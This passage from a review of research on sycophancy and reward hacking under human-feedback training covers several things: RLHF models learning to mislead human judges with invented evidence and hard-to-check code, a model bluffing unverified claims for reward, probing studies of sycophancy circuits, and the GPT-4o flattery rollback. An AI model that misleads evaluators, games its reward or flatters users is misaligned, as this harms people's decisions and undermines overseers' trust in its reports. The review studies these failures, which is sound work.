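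The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had the full story and three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' overall error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
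|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the judges did not become careless either.

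The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. Its wrong programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but it passed every test the judge wrote. The mistake in the untrained model's program had been easy to find because the program's structure was simpler.

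As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found two serious problems in the code for the QuALITY experiment. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut the policy's input to 482. GPT-4o judged that this left too little information to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The reward models were not given the story at all.

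A policy that answered the remaining 12% of questions perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. The original model started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve by reading better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the final policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. Not all of this bias came from RLHF, since the released starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

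They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions.

| Model and prompts | Access to the story in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | Reward rose while accuracy fell slightly |
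| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full story for both | Reward rose and accuracy went from 49% to 72% |

The paper's training curve shows a slightly different gain for the last run, from 36% to 70%, but the gain is large either way. The last two runs differ only in access to the story, so lack of access evidently kept the model from learning to answer correctly.

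It is less clear that the missing text caused the reward hacking, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but it disappeared in their second run, when the stories were still missing, so the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference. One possibility is that the new prompts showed the reward model which quotations really came from the story, so the policy could gain less reward by inventing evidence.

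Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking in a way that excludes the pattern Wen and colleagues emphasised, in which approval rises while accuracy stays flat. Training may have made wrong answers more persuasive in the second run and in the third, where 28% of answers were wrong, but there is no way to know without human judges. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

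Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming model, although they found faults in that experiment too. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code that was hard to check, regardless of what raters liked. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they object that this experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

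Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique, published on a forum in December 2025. They said the reward model's flaws were deliberate. People with limited time cannot check a long text, so they withheld the story to imitate realistic supervision. They noted that widely used training software also shortens inputs, and that smaller developers may be unable to afford long ones. They still considered the deception unintended because they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

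The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy, because supervisors often cannot check everything, but a model that answers questions about a document would normally be given the document. Even the reward model had less to go on than the people it was supposed to imitate, since the judges in the study could search the story for three minutes. An appendix to the original paper does list the reward model's inputs, which do not include the story. But the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would have guessed from this that most of the training questions were unanswerable.

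### What a judge can check

The dispute does not overturn the observation that human judges accepted more wrong answers after training, but it changes the likely explanation. A reward model that cannot see the story must give an argument the same score whether the story supports or contradicts it. Reading the story carefully would therefore earn the policy more reward only if true arguments happened to sound better than false ones. Otherwise, the policy can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

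This would be true even if the reward model had learned from perfectly accurate ratings. The simulated feeding robot that spilled its food is a similar case. Its reward model had learned from correct preferences but had no information about the food. Both reward models need the missing information, which more ratings would not supply.

The programming control is probably the best evidence from Wen and colleagues on this point, because it varies how much the reward checks and avoids the problem of the missing stories. The model learned to write wrong programs that people accepted when the reward used only the two easiest tests. Using all the tests led it to write more correct programs and made judges' confidence a better guide to whether a program worked. However, the judges assessed a smaller sample in the control. Both rewards were also automatic tests, so the control does not show what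 the model would have learned from better-informed human raters.

Rewarding correct answers also improved accuracy in the QuALITY control, which raises a question about the critique. If that training used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right, and the reward model's lack of information may have done more harm than the policy's. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to the policy and the reward model at the same time, so their results cannot show which lack did more harm.

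A more informative experiment would give the policy the whole story and vary how much of it the reward model can see. Neither team tested a policy that has read everything with a rater who has not, which is the case that matters most for supervising capable systems. The experiment could also vary human raters' time or expertise. Wen and colleagues used one time limit for each task and only experienced judges, and they note that results might differ with more or less capable people. Ten minutes was too short for many of the programming students to find the errors, but an expert with an afternoon might have found most of them.

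## Probing studies of what feedback training changes inside a model

When a chatbot endorses a user's mistake, it may lack the right answer, or it may compute the right answer internally without that answer affecting the reply. In the second case, the model already has the knowledge the task requires, and feedback has shaped whether the reply depends on it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers record and alter the activity inside the network to tell them apart.

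A language model splits its prompt into tokens and passes them through several dozen layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations of the last token after the final layer determine what the model writes next.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's activations to find out what information they carry. To build one for truth, the experimenter has the model read a few hundred true and false statements, records the activations at one layer and token, and labels each record. A linear probe then computes

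score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the activations. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score high and false ones low, and new statements show whether the probe works. A common measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a probe for sycophancy was right 99.6% of the time at layer 15 of Gemma-3, an open model from Google. But a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a model's state is two numbers. The first is 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if not. If the reply depends only on the second number, the model endorses whatever the user believes, but a probe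 can still read the truth from the first number every time.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found gaps of this sort. The study asked six pretrained models, and further-trained versions of them, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two groups of texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Simple classifiers that used only short word sequences also separated the texts. A network that keeps a record of the words it has read will therefore contain enough information for a probe to separate them, whether or not it has any concept of AI authorship.

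### Switching parts off and copying their activity

To find out whether a model uses some information, an experimenter has to change that information inside the model. One way is to switch off a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the model with two numbers, zeroing the one that tracks truth would not change its behaviour.

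In another method, activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, such as a plain question and the same question with the user's wrong opinion added, and copies a component's activity from one run into the other. If copying activity from the plain run restores the right answer, the opinion's effect on that component helped cause the wrong answer.

These tests can mislead too. A large model may have several routes to the same result, so switching off one of them may not change the result even if that route normally contributes. Copying activations near the end of the network is not very informative, because by then they practically contain the answer.

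### Reading the feedback from a trained model

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to infer the feedback from a model's activations. This is a different team from the one that studied hidden objectives. "Learned feedback patterns" is their term for changes in activations that arise during feedback training and help the model earn better feedback. They trained small models (70 million to 2 billion parameters) on up to three tasks. One used reinforcement learning to make continuations of film reviews sound positive. The other two used DPO, one with preferences for helpful and harmless replies and the other with preferences for toxic replies.

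For the film reviews, the reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The researchers added up the ratings of the words in a text, divided by five and limited the result to between −10 and +10. So they knew the true feedback for each word and could compare it with an estimate from the model's internals.

The estimate came from sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For "great", it was the distance between the activations for that word and those for "okay". For "awful", it was the negative of the corresponding distance. A probe then learned to predict these values using input from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as a few active features drawn from a larger set.

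| Model | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The probes usually got the sign right but captured almost nothing about how good or bad a word was. The correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best value, 0.093, means only about 55% of pairs were in the same order, and it was the only one clearly different from zero (p = 0.014). For GPT-Neo, the probe scored "precious" at −0.81, while people had rated it 2.7.

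Marks and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned the finer ratings, since the estimates were better for words the models produced often. They also acknowledge that the probe's task was hard and its training data unbalanced. The distance is a questionable measure, because an unusual word might move the activations far without being especially positive.

In the DPO tasks, the probes only had to tell positive feedback from negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. The texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and the researchers swapped the labels for the model they had trained to be toxic, so a probe that merely detected toxic text would have done equally well in both tasks. The baseline in the film task was a probe with random weights, so comparing against it also can't show whether a model carried the same information before feedback training.

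In the only causal test, the researchers switched off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These features evidently accounted for little of what the models had learned.

### Whether a sycophantic model detects the error

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model agrees. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, sets out two explanations. In "blind agreement", the model has learned to please the user and does not distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. In the "registered-but-overridden" account, the model recognises the error as it would any false statement, but later processing produces agreement anyway. Blind agreement would call for a more capable model, whereas if the model has registered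 the error, developers could try to make its replies depend on that recognition.

Pandey argues that models register the error. The experiments used two kinds of prompt, with different trivia questions in each. In one, the user stated an answer and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. For each kind of prompt, Pandey ranked the model's attention heads by how much their average output differed between prompts with a wrong answer and prompts with a right one. Pandey then compared the top √N heads in the two rankings, where N is the number of heads in the model. The two sets would share about one head by chance.

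In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that involved judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 13. It dropped to 5 with a task that didn't involve judging correctness.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model agreed with false claims 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Silencing other heads with equally large output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing. The shared heads therefore seem to restrain agreement with false claims, and the model can judge isolated statements without them.

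The overlap extends to lying. When Pandey instructed seven models to assert something false, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for lying were also top heads for sycophancy. Questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, also involved many of the same heads. But on these questions the heads' output had almost nothing in common with the signal for factual errors, and silencing the heads had small effects in inconsistent directions.

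This is good evidence that a model can contain a signal that a claim is wrong and that the signal can reduce agreement. It is weaker evidence that the signal is present when models do agree, because the rankings average over all the prompts, including those where the model didn't agree. Gemma-2-2B also couldn't answer many of the questions. If half of the statements were false, a model that could answer 38% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 69%. The unmodified model's 28% rate of sycophancy could come largely from questions it couldn't answer.

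### Where the pattern breaks down

Silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, where agreement with false claims fell by 61 points. The unmodified model had agreed with every false claim in the test and scored 50% on true-or-false questions. A model that always answered yes would produce both results, so Qwen3-8B may be a poor test of either explanation.

In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with its average changed sycophancy by 3.5 points. Pandey could not distinguish this from the effect of silencing random heads, and he attributes the result to alternative routes in large models. He also tried a broader intervention, the one that Fein and colleagues used to correct reward models. When he removed the direction that separates wrong claims from right ones from the model's activations, sycophancy rose by 10.5 points.

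The timing also differs between models. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between trials where the model resisted and trials where it agreed was largest before the final layer, which Pandey interprets as a sign of a late override. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. Even in the smaller models, the gap shows only that the two kinds of trial already differed at that point. The model may not have had the right answer in the trials where it went on to agree.

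Pandey does not recommend using these signals to monitor deployed systems. He estimates that a monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts reached 0.83 to 0.85 when recognising false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. The experiments covered only single exchanges and models with public weights.

### Less sycophancy with the same heads

Meta built Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 from the same pretrained model but trained them differently afterward, so Pandey could compare the two at 70 billion parameters.

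| Measure | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with the true-or-false task | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Agreement after removing the direction that separates wrong from right claims | 49.5% | 30.5% |

Sycophancy fell by a factor of eleven, while most of the shared heads remained. Removing the direction had a larger effect in Llama 3.3 (27 points) than in Llama 3.1. Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the circuit without removing it. "Masks" is an odd word, because the heads seem to carry the signal that a claim is wrong, and we would expect a less sycophantic model to keep them. Something else must have changed, because Llama 3.3 without this direction still agreed less often than the unmodified Llama 3.1. Meta's update changed many things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison what human ratings contributed.

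Pandey therefore ran a controlled version, using DPO to train two models on 1,000 comparisons. Half the prompts contained a wrong opinion and half a right one, so a model that always disagreed would not do well. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A sycophancy probe's accuracy at recognising false statements barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

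Preference training can also increase sycophancy without changing the heads much. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.846 before this training and 0.848 after. In these small models, then, preference training changed how often the models agreed far more than it changed their internal distinction between right and wrong claims.

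### When the user's opinion takes effect

According to the registered-but-overridden account, a model works out the right answer and then abandons it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where this happens. They gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions in which the user believed a wrong answer. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time.

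The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was strongly favoured in the first ten layers. When the prompt was a plain question, a preference for the right answer grew in the later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer overtook the right one at about layer 19.

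Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also note that the model never forms a strong preference for the right answer when an opinion is present. The opinion seems to prevent the answer from emerging rather than overturn it. Copying activations from the plain run into the run with an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. They did this at layer 32, the last layer, so the test does not show how the opinion produces its effect.

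Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied the earlier layers. They used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. This excludes most cases of simple ignorance. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, so the model chose a different letter for a legitimate reason.

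They then copied the last token's activations from the plain run into the altered runs, one layer at a time. When the letters were swapped, this restored the original choice only from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, where the model retrieves its answer. When a user's opinion was added, it worked from around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token before the model retrieved an answer. A small set of heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Probes on these heads could identify the user's answer, but could identify the correct one only weakly.

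Silencing a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and had little effect on its answers to plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer, so not all sycophancy works the same way.

This suggests something between agreeing blindly and detecting the user's error. The model has the knowledge, since it can answer the question when no opinion is given, but the user's opinion changes what it retrieves. It may never compare the user's claim with the truth.

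Silencing the heads that Pandey identified usually increased sycophancy, while silencing those that Chen and colleagues identified reduced it. The results are compatible because Pandey looked for heads that respond to whether a claim is wrong, and Chen and colleagues looked for heads that carry the user's claim. The prompts may also matter, since Pandey's included "Am I correct?", which invites the model to check the claim, whereas Chen and colleagues had the model complete a sentence that began "I believe the answer is".

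### Agreement that comes from uncertainty

A model may also change its answer because it was unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking each question up to 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the samples that gave each answer. If a model always gives the same answer, H is 0. If it divides its answers evenly between two options, H is 1 bit. The researchers then had the model choose among four options, offered it a fifth that was always wrong, and recorded whether it switched. The table gives the average switching rates of seven models.

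| Questions | Model certain (H = 0) | Model uncertain (H above 0) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

Some models switched far more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when it was certain and 77.2% when it was not. Deferring to someone else when unsure is often sensible, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that a model is seeking approval. But uncertainty explains only a small part of the total, since the overall rates would have fallen by only two or three points if the models had switched as rarely on uncertain questions as on certain ones.

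Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training, but acknowledge that they did not compare these models with versions that lacked it. A model can also give the same wrong answer 100 times, so certainty in this sense does not imply knowledge. In the main experiment, the researchers only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that anyone believed it. Models generally switched more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to the user, and even more when it attributed the suggestion to a physician or a panel of economists.

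### Bluffing without human raters

Training can make a model's reports differ from what it represents internally, even when no person rates its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on logic puzzles that asked whether a goal followed from some facts and rules. If the goal did not follow, the model could earn r points by saying so and giving a demonstration that a program accepted. It could also claim that the goal did follow, without a valid proof, and receive a guaranteed b points.

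If a model's demonstrations succeed with probability p, it earns more by bluffing whenever

b > p × r

One of the models started with p at 0.77, so with r at 1 and b at 0.9, it would earn an average of 0.77 points for an honest attempt and 0.9 for a bluff. No run collapsed into bluffing if honest attempts earned more than bluffs at the start. Runs in which honest attempts initially earned much less usually did collapse. Some runs in which they earned only slightly less recovered because the model's demonstrations improved during training.

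Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to distinguish solvable puzzles, whose goal could be derived, from unsolvable ones. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, and it still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. However, at its original cut-off, it classified 55% to 98% of the unsolvable puzzles as solvable. Training had shifted the activations for these puzzles in the direction of the bluff but had kept the two groups apart.

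The incentive to bluff came from rewarding a claim that the program did not check. Raters create the same incentive when they reward a claim they cannot check, so a gap between a model's activations and its answers does not by itself show that the model learned to please people. The probe result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and one artificial task. Bottman and Oblomkov used the probe only to read activations, so the result does not show whether the bluffing models still used the distinction for anything.

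### Whether training adds anything new

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a well-known form of the view that feedback selects among existing concepts. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the hypothesis has been hard to test because its terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" are undefined. Its supporters cite different findings: a few examples can be enough to adapt a model, few parameters need to change, and prompting alone can achieve much of the effect. Critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a little further training, and they have shown that it keeps improving on many tasks.

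Some of the evidence on sycophancy supports the hypothesis. Pandey examined one untuned model, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that 7 of its top 15 heads for sycophancy were also among its top 15 for true-or-false questions, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, including OPT, Falcon and Pythia, which had no training on human feedback. All seven adopted the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time. Ordinary text could teach a model to repeat an answer it has just read, especially if it doesn't know a better one. The habit can therefore form without human approval, though approval may strengthen it.

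Laubrock's experiments test the hypothesis more directly and support only part of it. Further training made the models worse on average at judging whether a text came from an AI, but better at judging whether negated statements were true. Probes could identify the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models answered poorly, and further training corrected this. In both tasks, the information was already available in the pretrained models, and further training changed how their answers depended on it.

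However, the change also involved earlier steps of processing. In two models with a saved copy from each stage of training, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. For authorship, this traced the change to weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying the activations for the tokens after the text transferred the change, but copying those for the text did not. Training seems to have mostly altered how the model drew on the text when answering. The change occurred while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues, so preference training did not cause it.

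In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began ranking chat messages in reverse order. A probe trained on news in the original model made the same reversal. The labels appear to have selected a distinction that the model already had, which was right for news but wrong for chat. Selecting an existing distinction can therefore produce the same kind of error that the robot made when it learned colour instead of size, even when every label is correct.

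### Editing a cue out of a reward model

The cues that reward models rely on can also come from pretraining. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the preference for elaborate formatting that RM-Bench had revealed in reward models. They used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B rather than on a reward model.

Researchers wrote 500 pairs of identically worded replies, one in plain text and the other with headings, bold type and similar markings. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version and kept the top ten. One of these responded to the asterisks that mark bold type. When a reward model scored a reply, they set the ten features to zero and rebuilt the model's activations from the remaining features.

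They tested six reward models on the same benchmark. The averages in the table come from their results for the individual models.

| Style of the replies | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply has the more elaborate style | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both replies have the same style | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Wrong reply has the more elaborate style | 46.2% | 53.5% |

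The edit weakened the bias with little loss of accuracy when style was equal. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to length, which the edit did not target. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an autoencoder, reduced accuracy much more, leaving it between 48% and 60% overall.

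The features came from the pretrained model, so reward training did not have to create them. They were concentrated in layers 1 to 3, but Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later activations badly. They think reward training changed the later layers more. If so, those layers could contain new features that this method would miss.

Reward training does seem to determine how much each feature counts. The researchers took the features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and removed them from the other five. All five became more accurate when the wrong reply had the more elaborate style, but the side effects varied greatly. When the correct reply had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.7% in the reward model URM and from 91.9% to 54.2% in another, Tulu.

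## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments so far used stand-ins, such as programs in place of raters or paid readers in place of people who needed an answer. Deployed chatbots have more users than any laboratory could recruit, and those users bring their own problems. The models are also often newer than those in published experiments. But outsiders rarely have a control group to examine, because companies tend to change several things in one update and publish little about the training. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long, but its section on the training process has only one sentence about how Anthropic shaped the model's behaviour after pretraining.

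### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

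OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, described the training in more detail. GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

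OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how reweighting could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data favour the flattering one by 1.5 points. Users' tastes and the primary signal stay the same, and only the weights change. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs data 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. If the two signals have equal weight, it trails by 0.25 points. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the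 candid reply by about 150 in the first case and divide them by about 12 in the second.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

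OpenAI's A/B test compared versions of the model by user approval. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of data as the new reward. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of good advice, the result would have looked like an improvement in this test. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring correctness separately from approval, which is much harder to do for advice about someone's life.

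After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release. In its first account, OpenAI promised training that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### Ratings from users and from paid annotators

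Paid annotators usually follow instructions and compare two replies to a question that doesn't affect them personally. Anthropic, for example, hires workers through data platforms to choose the outputs they prefer. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down rates a single reply, often about their own affairs, without instructions on what makes a reply good. Most users can also ignore the buttons, so those who click them may not be typical.

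Users have some advantages over annotators as raters, because they know what they meant to ask and can find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User ratings are probably most useful when the user can check the result and least useful when the user is involved in the dispute they are asking about. The votes for bad moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena fit this pattern, but a clean comparison would need users and annotators to judge the same replies.

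Hall and Hart tested what users like in an experiment published in October 2026, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explored their own thinking more deeply.

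The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Training on users' approval would be expected to produce this result, but the experiment did not examine how the default model had been trained. People can also feel they have learned something without having learned it, though the longer and more developed replies also suggest learning.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a larger experiment in *Science* in March 2026, which Lee summarises in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026). Among 2,405 participants, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the sycophancy. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

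These results suggest a problem with OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. If people want to return to a chatbot that flatters them, a measure based on whether they return would reward flattery too. Users' satisfaction might change after several months, once they have lived with the consequences of the advice, but neither experiment followed people for that long.

### What leaderboard votes reward

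Public leaderboards turn users' preferences into rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site originally fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model had a single strength. In August 2024 its organisers published a version that also accounts for style:

gap = strength of model A − strength of model B + weighted differences in style

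The style features were the length of the reply and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249 per standard deviation, while no kind of formatting exceeded 0.031. If two replies were otherwise evenly matched, one that was a standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. This is a modest effect on one vote, but it equals about 43 points on the site's rating scale, and several models near the top can fall within a range that size.

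Once the organisers controlled for style, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. They adjusted statistically, without editing any replies, so the adjustment can't separate padding from useful detail. If better models tend to write fuller answers, it may also remove some of the credit they earned for quality.

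A dispute in April 2025 showed how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for these votes. Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it second. The entry was an experimental chat version that Meta described as optimised for conversation, not the version it had released for download. The site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they published more than 2,000 of its contests so people could read the replies. When they added the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

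The two versions of the same model ranked about 30 places apart, so a high rank is weak evidence of what a model can do. The experimental version was not necessarily worse at the tasks. Voters may have been right to find it more pleasant to talk to, but its rank does not show whether its answers were more or less accurate.

### Whether newer chatbots are less sycophantic

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparisons between successive models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, tested ChatGPT through its ordinary chat interface. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, and it escalated conversations and reinforced delusions less, but the updated models still showed substantial levels of these behaviours. Conversations with nearly the same average level could also develop very differently from turn to turn, so the average may not show that a conversation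 is steadily getting worse.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar trend in its models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, became slightly more common. A model can reduce its agreement score without getting better at judging when the user is right. Reward models had a comparable problem when their developers overcorrected for length.

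Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on an automated audit, in which one language model probes another in simulated scenarios. The September 2026 audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A third model scored each transcript on several dozen dimensions, whether or not they were relevant to the scenario. For instance, a conversation about personal finance counts towards the score for sexual content. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They do not estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter a given behaviour.

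Progress also varies with the source of the pressure. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often than they did followed system prompts telling it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. The pressure here comes from an instruction rather than a user's belief, so this isn't sycophancy in the strict sense. But a model can evidently become less flattering and still be willing to say false things when told to.

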